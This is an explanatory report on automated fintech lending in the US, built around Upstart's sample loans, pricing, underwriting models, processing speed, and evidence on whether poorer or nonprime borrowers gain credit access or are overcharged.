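# Automated fintech lending: its benefits, its risk of overcharging poor borrowers, and the consumer law that applies

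## What automated lending is and what overcharging means

In automated fintech (financial technology) lending, a lender takes applications on a website or app and uses software to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, decide whether to lend and set the price, mostly without a person stepping in. Estimating the chance of repayment and deciding whether to lend on that basis is called underwriting. US lenders have been automating underwriting since the 1970s, first with credit scores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Machine Learning in Consumer Lending* (2023). Online lenders added internet applications, new kinds of data and models that learn from past loans.

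Supporters expect automated lending to bring faster and cheaper credit to people banks turn away. Critics fear that the software also lets lenders charge poor people more than their loans cost to make. Both "overcharge" and "poor borrower" have several meanings, and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning a writer intends.

### One loan and the companies behind it

Upstart, a California company founded in the early 2010s, publishes a sample loan based on the rates it offered in June 2026. The borrower takes out $10,000 for 60 months at 19.08% interest. After an origination fee of 8.15%, or $815, the borrower receives $9,185. The 60 monthly payments of $261 add up to $15,660, which is $6,475 more than the borrower received.

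When a borrower applies through Upstart, the formal lender is usually a partner bank or, in some cases, a credit union. The fintech company finds the customer, prices the loan and collects the payments. Borrowers see this arrangement mainly in the small print. For example, ConsumerAffairs' *Partner Disclosures* lists Cross River Bank or Pathward as the lender on personal loans that people find at Achieve.com.

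The partner may then keep the loan, or Upstart may buy it, either to resell immediately to institutional investors or to keep. When Upstart has agreed to buy a loan, the partner only has to hold it for a set period of three days or more, according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. In the first half of 2026, investors bought 61% of the loans made through Upstart, by dollar value, while partners kept or bought 31% and Upstart held 8%. Upstart says investors supply capital for riskier loans that banks and credit unions may not find worth holding.

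Upstart charges the partner for the use of its software and for any borrower it refers, and it pays the partner a premium and a monthly fee on loans the partner does not keep. Whoever owns the loan pays Upstart to collect the instalments. Fees brought in $625 million of Upstart's $673 million revenue in that half-year, so it earns mostly by arranging loans and little by holding them. The borrower's rate includes a target return for investors. Upstart's blended target on recent personal loans is about 10.8% a year after servicing fees.

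Partner banks have been central to US online lending. The Federal Reserve (2023) estimated that fintech lenders working with specialist banks sent 35% of the 1.4 billion personal loan offers that Americans received in 2022, compared with 7% for fintech lenders without a bank partner. Some of the largest companies are now becoming banks themselves. LendingClub, one of the first online lenders, already had a bank in 2022 and has since renamed itself Happen (PYMNTS, *Happen Doubles Loan Issuance Through App as Deposits Grow 22%*, 2026). In July 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, conditionally approved a bank for Upstart (PYMNTS, *Upstart Receives Conditional OCC Approval for Bank Charter*, 2026). Pape (2026) wrote in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that this bank is to become the "primary originator" of Upstart's loans and displace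 the partner banks, while the investors who buy the loans keep their role.

### The vocabulary of price and risk

Interest is the charge for borrowing money, calculated on what the borrower still owes. At 19.08% a year, the first month's interest on $10,000 is $159. The other $102 of the payment reduces the debt, so the interest portion shrinks every month. Lenders may also charge an origination fee, generally 1% to 10% of the loan, though many charge none (Fortune, 2026). The sample loan's fee is toward the upper end of that range.

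The annual percentage rate, or APR, combines interest and most mandatory fees into one yearly figure. For the sample loan it is 23.37%, more than four percentage points above the interest rate, because the borrower pays interest on $10,000 but receives only $9,185. The gap can be much wider. Upstart also offers a 12-month, $1,000 loan with no interest, so its APR comes entirely from the origination fee.

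A borrower who fails to repay as agreed is in default. Lenders watch for late payment as an early sign, often using 60 days as the threshold. In the second quarter of 2026, 3.81% of Americans with an unsecured personal loan (one with no house or car as security) were at least 60 days late, according to TransUnion's *Q2 2026 Highlights Unsecured Personal Loans* (2026). TransUnion is one of the three national agencies that keep records of people's borrowing. Only 1.95% of the dollars owed were that late, because people who fall behind tend to have smaller loans.

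A credit score is a number, calculated from those records, that predicts default. The two main US brands, FICO and VantageScore, both run from 300 to 850. People with scores at or above a cutoff are "prime" and can expect ordinary bank credit. Everyone below it is "nonprime", including the lowest group, "subprime". The cutoff is a convention. TransUnion counts a VantageScore of 661 as prime, whereas Fortune (2025) describes FICO scores from 580 to 669 as "fair" and anything below 580 as "bad", so a score of 665 can be prime in one table and only "fair" in another.

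Bruckner (2018), in *The Promise and Perils of Algorithmic Lenders’ Use of Big Data*, separates ordinary algorithms, which follow instructions that a programmer wrote, from learning algorithms, which learn how to do a task without such instructions. An ordinary program might refuse every applicant with a score under 620. To build a learning model, a lender instead gathers records of what it knew about past borrowers at the start of their loans and whether they paid each instalment. The software finds the combinations of facts that best separate borrowers who paid from those who did not. It uses these patterns to estimate a new applicant's risk of default, without needing an explanation of why past borrowers defaulted.

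A lender sees repayment only from people who took its loans, so its training records leave out everyone else. Upstart's founder described one remedy in the company's *2025 Annual Report*. By the end of 2025, Upstart had more than 100 million repayment events to train on, and it had added past applicants who never borrowed through it by matching them to similar loans they took elsewhere. He reported a gain in accuracy more than 100 times as large on loans that Upstart had not previously won. This suggests that the earlier model had learned little about those people, though it is weak evidence of how accurate the model is now.

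### How much Americans borrow this way, and who they are

Americans owed $281 billion in unsecured personal loans in the second quarter of 2026, up 9.6% from a year earlier, according to TransUnion. About 26.9 million people had at least one. The amount owed equals about 1.5% of the $19.1 trillion in total household debt that IBTimes UK's *US Homeowners Tap Their Houses for Cash at the Fastest Pace* (2026) reports for the third quarter. Most of the activity is in small loans that turn over quickly. Lenders made 6.4 million new personal loans in the first quarter of 2026. Measured by number of loans, not dollars, fintech lenders made 45% of them, up from 39.8% a year earlier, while finance companies made 26.9%, credit unions 14.3% and traditional banks 10.8%. Upstart alone arranged 983,370 loans worth $7.7 billion in half a year, including some car and home-equity loans, and 91% of them involved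 none of its staff.

The next table combines TransUnion's figures on new loans with the balances in its *Q2 2026 Consumer Lending Industry Insights* (2026). It covers every type of lender, not only fintech companies.

| VantageScore band | Share of new loans, Q1 2026 | Average new loan, Q1 2026 | Share of dollars owed, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (300–600) | 38.2% | about $2,260 | 11.5% |
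| Near prime (601–660) | 27.6% | $4,900 | 18.2% |
| Prime (661–720) | 15.6% | $10,000 | 24.1% |
| Prime plus (721–780) | 10.2% | $16,300 | 23.0% |
| Super prime (781 and above) | 8.4% | $18,700 | 23.0% |

Nonprime borrowers take two-thirds of new loans but owe less than a third of the money. The average price per dollar lent therefore mostly reflects what prime borrowers pay, while the average per loan mostly reflects what nonprime borrowers pay, so two accurate studies of the same market could report quite different typical prices.

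The best recent profile of online borrowers is in Experian's *State of fintech 2025* (2025). Experian, another of the three agencies, found that they were younger than other borrowers and had an average credit score of about 665, against 703 for all US consumers. They had shorter credit histories, more open accounts (5.3 against 4.2) and slightly more debt ($18,800 against $16,800), and they were using 57.6% of their available credit against 48.8%. So the typical customer already borrows a good deal and is known to lenders. But Experian chose the digital lenders, did not name them, and left out small-dollar loans, so its averages probably make the market as a whole look better than it is.

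### Four meanings of overcharging

People who say that a lender overcharges may be comparing the price with any of four things. The examples are invented.

| The price is higher than | Example |
|---|---|
| the borrower's risk and the cost of the loan justify | A rate of 15% would cover the lender's costs and expected losses and leave an ordinary profit, but the borrower pays 19%. |
| an equally risky person pays | Two applicants have the same chance of default; one pays 15% and the other 19%. |
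| the lender disclosed | The lender promises a loan without fees, then deducts $815. |
| the law allows | The legal maximum for the loan is an APR of 20%, and the lender charges 23%. |

Used alone, "overcharge" means the first of these, a price above risk and cost. The break-even rate is the rate at which a lender exactly covers its funding, running costs and expected losses, and anything above it is the markup. Some markup is ordinary profit, without which nobody would lend, so a markup is not necessarily an overcharge. It is hard to decide how much is ordinary, but one practical test is whether some groups of borrowers pay a much larger markup than others.

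That test draws on the comparison between equally risky people, but the two can give different results. If a lender adds ten percentage points of unnecessary markup to every loan, it overcharges everyone, even though it treats equally risky borrowers the same. If it lends to one customer at a loss to win her business and charges an identical customer the break-even rate, he pays more than she does but isn't overcharged for his risk.

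The Truth in Lending Act, a US statute, requires clear disclosure of credit terms, according to an Upstart investor filing reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. The sample loan lists its rate, its fee, its APR and the sum the borrower will receive. This information addresses complaints about hidden charges but does not show whether 23.37% is a fair price for that borrower's risk, which depends on a default estimate and costs that the example does not include.

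A legal price is not necessarily a low one. Many US states cap interest through usury laws, but which cap applies can depend on who formally makes the loan. The Federal Reserve observed in the figure notes to its 2023 study that fintech lenders get around usury laws by working with specialist banks. A price can therefore exceed a state's cap and still be legal. Conversely, a very small loan to a risky borrower can cost so much to make that a lender would lose money at the legal maximum. A price above that maximum would then be illegal but not an overcharge.

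### Poor, nonprime and protected borrowers

Writers on unfair lending often conflate people with low incomes, people with low credit scores, and people whom discrimination law protects. On a single page, Bruckner's article moves from Amazon's treatment of "minority and low-income customers" to lenders' exclusion of people who have too little credit history for a score. The analogy has some basis, because the Congressional Research Service notes that a thin credit history correlates with age, income, race and ethnicity. But many people belong to one group and not another. A low-paid cleaner who has paid every bill for twenty years may have a prime score, while a surgeon who missed a run of card payments may not. Millions of Americans have no score at all and are, strictly speaking, neither prime nor nonprime.

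The error can be large. Suppose nonprime borrowers pay a markup of 6 points and prime borrowers pay 2, whatever their incomes, and that half of low-income borrowers and 40% of everyone else are nonprime. The average markup is then 4 points for low-income borrowers and 3.6 for the rest, so the gap is 4 points by credit score but only 0.4 by income. The income gap would be larger if poor nonprime borrowers paid more than better-off people with the same scores, but a study that sorts people only by score cannot detect this. To infer that poor borrowers pay too much from evidence that nonprime borrowers do, one needs to know how far the two groups overlap and whether income affects the markup within each score band.

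Few sources describe borrowers by income, since credit agencies' figures usually sort people by credit score. The New York Fed's *The Role of Fintech in Unsecured Consumer Lending* is an exception and is meant to describe borrowers with low and moderate incomes. But its breakdowns by income come from one online lender, Prosper, whose customers may not resemble those of its competitors.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US statute on discrimination in lending, covers sex, race, colour, national origin, religion, marital status, age and income from public assistance, but not low income as such. A lender that charges poor people more may therefore break no discrimination law, unless the practice also affects one of the listed groups in a way that meets the legal tests. A lender can also overcharge the poor while treating racial groups equally. If it charged every low-income customer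 five percentage points too much, Black and white alike, a comparison of racial groups with similar incomes would find no gap.

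## How software handles a loan application, and what speed is worth

An online loan goes through much the same steps as a loan from a bank branch, with software handling most of them. *Consumer Bitcredit and Fintech Lending* (Odinet, 2018) describes how a branch borrower filled in paperwork across a desk from a loan officer, who checked the person's credit scores, income, debts and assets. This could take days or weeks. Online lenders at the time usually answered within two or three days, and some now need about a minute. Fast Cash, a small loan studied by the behavioural science non-profit ideas42 (2025), offers up to $2,000 with no credit score check and a decision in as little as 60 seconds.

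### From the form to the money

In a branch, a clerk typed the applicant's handwritten name, address, employer and income into the bank's system, sometimes with mistakes. Online, the applicant types a few details and the software can fill in others from the lender's or a credit agency's records. This reduces typing errors, but the software may match the applicant to someone with a similar name or to an old address, and an applicant in a hurry may confirm the wrong details without reading them.

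Next the lender has to establish who is applying. Where a clerk once compared the customer with a driving licence, software checks the name, date of birth and identity number against databases, or compares a selfie with a photo of an identity card. An applicant can fail the check because of a recent change of name or a blurred photo. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) studied a Mexican online lender that asked for both photos and still had an employee phone first-time borrowers to verify their identity.

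Loan officers used to check income by reading payslips and bank statements. Many online lenders now ask applicants to link a bank account, which lets the software read the deposits directly. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) describes mortgage platforms that fetch bank statements and tax returns electronically, compare the application with employment, property, marriage and divorce records, and test whether recent deposits match the payslips. These checks work best for people with one employer and a regular salary. A waitress's cash tips may never reach her account, and the software may count a loan from her brother as pay.

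Fraud screening once depended on a clerk noticing an altered payslip, but software can look for patterns across many applications. Upstart, for example, uses its models to detect loan stacking, in which a borrower takes loans from several lenders before any of them can see the other loans. An honest person who asks five lenders for quotes on the same afternoon may at first look like a loan stacker, and a lender may stop her application without telling her what looked suspicious.

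The software then estimates the risk, decides whether to lend and shows an offer, often with a choice of amounts and repayment dates. A loan officer might have asked about a missed payment and learned that the applicant had been in hospital. Lenders call such details soft information, and Fuster and colleagues warn that lenders may judge borrowers less well without them.

Finally, the borrower signs with a click and the lender sends the money, though this step is not always fully automated. The Mexican lender advertised loans in "minutes", but its staff collected approved loans in a spreadsheet and sent them to the bank in batches two to four times a day. The median wait was 18 hours for first-time borrowers and three hours for repeat borrowers.

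Most of these errors are small, and a clerk could have settled them with one question, but online there may be no employee to ask it. Some lenders pass the file to an employee or let the applicant upload another document, so a failed check does much less harm there than at other lenders.

### How much of the work people still do

Upstart's automation rate was 91% in the first half of 2026 and 92% a year earlier, but it covers only loans that customers took out. Of all requests for an interest rate, 19.2% ended in a loan, which implies roughly five million requests, four million of them without a loan. Upstart turned some of those people down, others presumably disliked the price, and an unknown number may have given up when the software could not confirm their income or identity. Because the automation rate excludes all of them, a lender could report a very high one and still lose many honest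 applicants at the checks.

The definition also varies by product. Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated if no employee had to step in between the first request and the payout. For car and home loans, it counts only the steps up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the money is paid out. Even by that easier test, only a little over a quarter of home loans qualified in the first quarter of 2026, according to Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Home loans took six days on average from application to signing, which is fast for the industry. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Technology*, a trade-news page, banks and credit unions were struggling in late 2025 to compete with lenders that use automation to close home equity loans faster.

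Much of the remaining work is paperwork, and lenders are trying out agents built on language models, the software behind chatbots, to do it. Older programs could turn a scanned payslip into text and flag a missing field. A language-model agent can also read a document in an unfamiliar layout, compare it with the rest of the file and write to the applicant for a missing page. It is hard to tell how widely lenders use these agents. HFS Research, a consultancy that worked with the IT company Cognizant, wrote in 2025 that agents were quickly becoming core to how non-bank mortgage lenders process loans. In September 2025, Inside Mortgage Finance reported that the mortgage industry appeared to lag other sectors in adopting AI. Companies that sell the technology were involved in both accounts, and they benefit from saying either that everyone else already uses it or that their customers are behind.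 Neither account is therefore good evidence of how much lenders use agents or how often the agents misread documents.

### What faster processing is worth

About twenty years ago, a typical mortgage took 45 to 60 days to close, according to Chrisman Commentary (2025), a trade newsletter. Rocket Mortgage, which Quicken Loans introduced in 2015, could approve an application in as little as eight minutes, but the borrower still had to wait for the remaining steps before closing.

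Fuster and colleagues used data on nearly all US mortgages from 2010 to 2016 to compare total processing times at lenders whose entire application ran online with those at other lenders. Among similar loans and borrowers, the online lenders were about 10 days faster, a fifth of the average processing time. They were 14.6 days faster for refinancing (replacing an existing mortgage, usually to get a lower rate) and 9.2 days faster for home purchases. When applications doubled nationally, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders but only 7.5 days longer at online ones.

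Fuster and colleagues found that among similar loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which mainly serve lower-income borrowers, default rates were about 25% lower at online lenders. This suggests that the faster lenders were not careless. But the comparison is between different lenders' customers, and people who are comfortable applying online may also be better at keeping up with payments.

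Yoon (2025) argues that borrowers who have been through a slow mortgage closing are less likely to refinance when rates fall, and so keep paying too much. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers to Reentry* (2025), compares borrowers by how busy their loan officer was, which is close to random. A closing delay of 60 days or more cut quarterly refinancing by 16–24%, apparently because borrowers stopped trusting the lender. Yoon estimates that each delayed borrower overpays by $6,500 to $8,500 in today's money.

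The Philadelphia Fed's *Do Mortgage Borrowing Experiences Differ by Race and Ethnicity?* (2025) reports a much stronger link, finding that borrowers who reported delays when buying a home later refinanced about half as often. The lower estimate is probably closer to the true effect, because people who report delays may differ from other borrowers in ways that also affect refinancing. Both papers find that some groups face more delays than others. In the Philadelphia Fed's paper, Black borrowers taking out a conventional loan to buy a home were about 20 percentage points more likely to report a delay than comparable white borrowers, and in the earlier version of Yoon's paper, low-income households had delays more often. Faster processing could therefore most help the borrowers who have faced the most delays, provided that the software does not stop their applications for extra checks.

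Vendors publish larger gains. Snapdocs, which sells software for closing mortgages online, released research in which its customers were 18 days faster than other lenders, according to National Mortgage Professional's *STRATMOR Study Proves Lenders Close Faster With Snapdocs* (2024). The lenders reported their own figures. The time measured also included passing the loan on to investors, so borrowers would not have noticed all 18 days.

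### The case for slower loans

Cutting a home buyer's wait from two months to one is clearly useful, but it is less clear that borrowers gain from waiting one minute instead of one day. The Center for Financial Inclusion (2024) argues that making digital loans so easy to get has created new risks, especially for people in vulnerable circumstances, and calls for deliberately restoring some friction. After interviewing Fast Cash borrowers, ideas42 concluded that quick applications can lead people to pick loan options that do not suit them.

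Burlando and colleagues tested how a delay in receiving a loan affects repayment. The lender they studied offered 1,500 to 3,000 pesos (about $75 to $150) for seven to 30 days, at APRs of up to 478.8%. Borrowers failed to repay 26.7% of the 11,512 loans in the sample, which ran from November 2018 to May 2019. Because the lender's staff sent out money in batches at irregular times, two similar people could apply within the same hour and get their money many hours apart. Borrowers did not know about the batches, so they could not time their applications around them.

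Borrowers who just missed a batch waited about 10 hours longer, roughly double the usual time, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to repay, which amounts to 21% fewer defaults. The researchers inferred the cutoff times from the payout records, but the result held up when they varied the method. In a plain comparison of fast and slow loans in the same data, however, slower loans went unpaid slightly more often, probably because applications with problems take longer to process. A similar bias could explain part of the low default rate at fast mortgage lenders.

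It is unclear why waiting helped, because the data do not show what people did with the money. Repayment improved mainly among married borrowers whose money arrived the next day. Burlando and colleagues suggest that a night's wait gave people time to reconsider or talk to their spouse. A less favorable explanation is that some borrowers could not wait, took a second loan elsewhere and used it to help repay the first. Repayment rose by 14.2 points among people with good credit scores, who would find a second loan easiest to get, and by a statistically insignificant 3.3 points among everyone else.

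The evidence is weak for the poorer borrowers in the sample. Repayment rose by 7.9 points among people with above-median incomes and by 2.8 points among those with below-median incomes, but the smaller increase and the gap between the two groups could each easily be due to chance.

Delay can also harm borrowers. If a woman needs $100 tonight to repair the car that takes her to work, waiting a day may lose her a shift's wages, which could be more than the loan would cost. Burlando and colleagues concede that some delayed borrowers may have been unable to meet an urgent need or may have borrowed more elsewhere. They call the overall effect on borrowers ambiguous, although the average borrower who missed a batch still had the money within a day. A compulsory wait would apply equally to the woman with the broken car and to someone about to gamble the money away. Unlike in the Mexican case, borrowers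 would know about the wait and could apply earlier or go to another lender.

A milder remedy is to pay out loans quickly and make it easy to cancel or return the money. At the Mexican lender, borrowers who changed their minds after approval instead had to contact customer service, and very few did.

### Who keeps the savings

Software can check a loan application more cheaply than a clerk, but there is little evidence that borrowers receive the savings. Fuster and colleagues found no significant difference between the interest rates of online and traditional lenders, so on average borrowers saved time but paid about the same. The FHA covers most losses on these loans, so lenders had little reason to reward lower default rates, but this would not have stopped them from passing on lower running costs.

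Some lenders charge more for speed, and some cash-advance apps charge extra for instant payout. Curinos' *In Unsecured Lending, Speed Can Mean Higher Profits* reports that the quickest lenders raised their average rates by one percentage point over two quarters, while competitors cut theirs by 0.2 points. Curinos, a data firm that serves lenders, concludes that even people with credit scores of 740 and above will pay a premium to get their money sooner. The fast lenders may differ from the rest in other ways that let them charge more. A borrower facing an overdue bill has less room to refuse a premium than these high-score customers, who have plenty of choice.

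The table shows roughly where the money goes by dividing Upstart's fees and main direct costs, taken from its accounts, by the number of loans it arranged.

| Per loan | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee revenue | $646 | $624 |
| Verifying borrowers and servicing loans | $105 | $94 |
| Finding borrowers | $164 | $183 |

Verifying and servicing a loan became $11 cheaper, but finding a borrower became $19 more expensive. Fees fell by $22, so borrowers, or the banks and investors that fund the loans, may have gained a little. The comparison is rough because Upstart's car and home lending grew several times over and it now counts each withdrawal from its new credit line as a loan. Even if the borrower received all of the $11 saving, it would change the price little, because it is only about 0.15% of the average loan of $7,600.

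Borrowers may gain more from the small loans that automation makes possible. Odinet notes that traditional lenders often find small short-term loans too expensive to make. If every loan cost $94 to check and service, that would be about 1% of a $10,000 loan but almost a fifth of a $500 one. Cutting that cost therefore matters most to people who borrow small sums, most of whom are nonprime. Even a lender that keeps the whole saving may start making loans that would previously have lost money.

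## How models judge risk, and who gains access to credit

A lender has to judge whether an applicant will repay. Supporters of automated lending expect software to do this better than an ordinary credit score.

### Building a default model

A lender building a model from records of past loans has to choose the facts the model will use, such as income, card balances and recent missed payments, and the outcome it will predict, called the target. One possible target is whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within the first year. With that target, a borrower who kept up the payments by skipping the rent counts as a success, and so does one who stopped paying in the second year.

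The traditional method is logistic regression, and lenders often call the result a scorecard. The scorecard gives each fact about an applicant a fixed weight, adds the weights up to a total, s, and turns the total into a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). An applicant whose total is −2 has an estimated 12% chance of default. If a missed payment adds 0.8 to the total, the estimate rises to 23%. The missed payment adds the same 0.8 for every applicant unless the lender writes in an exception.

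Boosted decision trees remove that restriction. A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they missed a payment last year or changed jobs recently. The software builds a small tree, builds another to correct its errors, and repeats this hundreds of times. The model can give a missed payment little weight for someone with ten years in the same job and a lot of weight for someone who opened four credit cards last month. It can also learn chance patterns in past loans that won't recur, and it has no short list of weights that a lender could use to explain a refusal.

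For this reason, lenders test a model on loans that weren't used to build it. Our lender might build its model from 70,000 of the loans and test it on the other 30,000. Loans from a later year are a harder test, because a model built in good times may fail in a recession.

### Accuracy and calibration

The usual measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk estimate to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%.

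Calibration, a different property, is how closely the default rate a model predicts for a group matches the group's actual rate. The invented figures below compare three models on the same 200 borrowers, 40 of whom default.

| | 100 safer borrowers | 100 riskier borrowers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who default | 10% | 30% | |
| Model A predicts | 10% | 30% | 66% |
| Model B predicts | 20% | 40% | 66% |
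| Model C predicts | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Model B ranks borrowers exactly as well as Model A, but it overestimates everyone's risk by ten points, so a lender that used it to set prices would overcharge all 200. Model C predicts the right total of 40 defaults but does not distinguish between the groups, so safer borrowers would pay for defaults among the riskier ones. A lender could truthfully call Model C well calibrated overall, so researchers check calibration separately for each group.

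### The gap that rejected applicants leave

A lender's records cover only its own borrowers, so they can be a poor guide to how other people would repay. If a lender approves only restaurant workers with large savings, its records will show that restaurant workers repay well, and a model built on those records could badly misjudge a waiter with no savings. If it turns down all restaurant workers, it cannot discover that some would have repaid.

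Data from Upstart seem to show this effect. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) found that among Upstart's borrowers, those with a credit score of 620 were about as likely to default as those with 660. Among applicants Upstart rejected, higher scores went with fewer defaults on credit cards. The researchers conclude that scores reveal little about many low-score borrowers, but selection probably explains part of the result. Upstart presumably lends to a person with a score of 620 only when the rest of the application looks good, so its low-score borrowers are less likely to default than other people with the same score.

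Researchers have ways to fill in some of the missing outcomes. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages, income and ethnicity. They checked whether people whose mortgage applications failed kept up with other debts, such as a car loan. They also used the fact that banks lend more readily just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve their local communities. The extra borrowers approved at those times show how people near the cutoff repay. Neither method gives much information about applicants whom every lender would refuse.

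### Good borrowers with poor scores

A FICO score combines payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%), according to Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2025), in *Fintech Innovations in Banking*. Salary, job, rent payments and savings do not count. A nurse who moved to the United States last year may therefore have a low score or none, even if she earns a steady wage and has never missed a bill. A lender that uses alternative data (information outside the traditional credit report) could see that she is likely to repay.

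*Invisible Primes* is the most detailed test of this idea. Upstart supplied the data and employs one of the three researchers, Carmichael, under an agreement meant to protect their independence. The data cover 770,523 loans from 2014 to early 2021, with an average size of $11,700 and an average APR of 22%. The average borrower had a credit score of 653 and an income of $67,000.

The researchers compared Upstart's decisions with those of a "traditional model" that Upstart had developed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. The traditional model, a logistic regression using more than 1,400 credit-report variables plus income and loan amount, had an AUC of 60%. Adding education, employment, the purpose of the loan and the applicant's device raised the AUC to 64%, and Upstart's own model, which combines many decision trees, reached 66%.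 About two-thirds of the improvement came from the extra data and one-third from the more complex method. The gain is useful but modest, since Upstart's model would rank about six more pairs correctly in every hundred.

The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approves 15–30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and offers them lower rates. The 2022 draft reports that Upstart borrowers with credit scores below 640 would have had a 70% chance of rejection under the traditional model. The draft's figure covers only people who got an Upstart loan, while the published figure also includes applicants whom both models would reject.

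Upstart used the same traditional model when it reported its approval rates and interest rates to the CFPB. Its evidence of more approvals at lower rates therefore compares two models run on the same applications. It does not show what banks or credit unions would have offered those people, and the choice of comparison model makes a large difference. The traditional model would have rejected about a quarter of Upstart's borrowers with credit scores below 660, while a simple grid of credit scores and debt-to-income ratios from a large bank would have rejected all of them.

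People with thin credit files (few accounts or a short history), salaried jobs and advanced degrees gained most. Education was the most important nontraditional variable and could change the estimated chance of default, which averaged 22%, by up to 4.2 percentage points. Applicants whom only the traditional model would have approved were older, had longer credit histories and were less likely to have gone to college. Those who found a loan elsewhere did worse over the following year than Upstart's borrowers, so Upstart may have been right about their risk. Still, advocates of wider access usually have poorer borrowers in mind than young graduates on a salary. The gains were larger in counties with more renters, minorities and immigrants, but county averages do not show which residents got the loans.

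Lenders can also use better predictions to serve people with high credit scores more than those with low scores. Cross River, one of Upstart's partner banks, noted that Upstart's lending to people with scores of 720 and above grew by 74% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, while its total lending grew by 52%.

### Banks that bought the tools

Some banks buy these tools from other companies. Jagtiani and colleagues studied large US banks that partnered with seven suppliers of software and alternative data, including Plaid, which gives lenders access to applicants' bank-account records. They compared the credit cards and mortgages each bank issued three to six months before a partnership with those it issued three to nine months after.

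The banks did not give a larger share of their cards to nonprime customers. But nonprime customers who got a card received limits about 8% higher than before, and those without a credit score received limits about 23% higher. This looks like wider access to credit for people who could already get a card. The evidence on whether they could handle the extra credit depends on one bank with an unusual approach to risk. After the partnerships, nonprime cardholders defaulted more often in the full sample, but slightly less often when that bank was left out. The bank is hard to dismiss as an outlier, because leaving it out shrank the sample of nonprime cards from about 1.66 million to 382,000.

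Nonprime mortgages defaulted less after the partnerships, but the banks also made a smaller share of their mortgages to nonprime borrowers, except through the government-backed FHA and VA programs. A bank that becomes choosier will see fewer defaults even if it finds no overlooked good borrowers. The study also has no comparison group of banks without the tools, so the changes might have happened without the partnerships.

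### What happened when a lender lost its data

Fintech lending apps in India typically required applicants to share their phone's contacts, call logs and text-message records. In 2019 Google barred Android apps from using such data for lending, while nothing changed for iPhone users. A 2026 working paper by Agarwal and colleagues, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*, compared Android and iPhone applicants to see what happened when a lender lost some of its alternative data. It used more than 200,000 applications to one large lender between 2017 and 2022.

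Approvals fell by 16 to 18 percentage points, while the default rate on approved loans barely changed. Younger, lower-income and first-time borrowers, and people from historically marginalised communities, were the most likely to lose access to credit. These results are better evidence that alternative data can help poor applicants than the Upstart study is, because they come from a real change in the data a lender had.

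The phone data helped the lender predict default, but they also let it threaten to call a late payer's family and colleagues. The lender may have cut approvals because it had lost that threat, even if its predictions were nearly as good as before. Android applications also rose by about 26% after the change, which would have lowered the approval rate if the new applicants were riskier. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that borrowers valued the added privacy at 20.8–36.3% of a month's income, and that consumers were slightly better off overall despite the lost loans.

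### Why poorer applicants may gain less

Better models cannot make up for information missing from a credit file. Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore predicted later default 7–9% less well, measured by AUC, for low-income or minority mortgage applicants than for others. Neither building a separate model for each group nor using machine learning with hundreds of variables changed the gap much. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of it.

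This imprecision most harms reliable payers in a poorly measured group, because the lender cannot distinguish them from the group's riskier members. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores across groups would close about half the gap in mortgage approvals. They also point out that the problem perpetuates itself, because people who cannot get credit now have less of a credit record when they apply later.

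Alternative data could add information to thin credit files, but such data also have gaps. VoxChina's *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments* reports that small-business borrowers who made more use of cashless payments were less likely to default. A lender that relies on this pattern will have less information about a market trader who earns and spends cash.

Most poorer Americans have a credit file, which differs from richer people's mainly in showing more missed payments. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records for more than 25 million people to census and tax data. About 91% of Americans had a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race or family background. By the same age, 62% of people from the poorest fifth of families had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment, compared with 20% from the richest fifth. The most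 common cause was an unpaid household bill, such as phone, electricity or gas. Giving lenders more data about people who have fallen behind may only confirm their bad records.

Bakker and colleagues also found calibration errors in credit scores. On average, the scores make people from poorer families look safer than they turn out to be, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. Among people with a score of 650, 54% of those from the poorest fifth of families fell seriously behind within four years, against 43% of those from the richest fifth. Among people aged 35 to 42 with that score, the figures were 61% for Black borrowers, 47% for white and 39% for Asian. The error is largest for people in their early to mid-twenties. A lender that set prices strictly by score would, on average, undercharge people from poorer families for their risk. However, the study sorts people by their parents'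 income, not their own, and it measures falling behind on any account, not defaulting on an online loan. Blattner and Nelson, who looked only at mortgage applicants, did not find this kind of error.

Yet Bakker and colleagues found that disadvantaged groups had lower scores than other people with the same later repayment record. Both results can hold because the score separates good and bad payers imperfectly. A reliable payer from a poor family has a credit file that looks much like those of people who fell behind, so she gets a lower score than an equally reliable payer from a rich family. Correcting the average error would lower her score further, unless the lender also found information that distinguished her from the people who fell behind.

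*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2020) examined how more powerful models affect US mortgages. According to Di Maggio and colleagues, it found that machine learning lowered the estimated risk of white non-Hispanic borrowers but not of other ethnic groups. Jagtiani and colleagues cite it as finding that machine learning gave more borrowers access to mortgages. The two summaries are compatible, since total lending can grow while some groups gain nothing.

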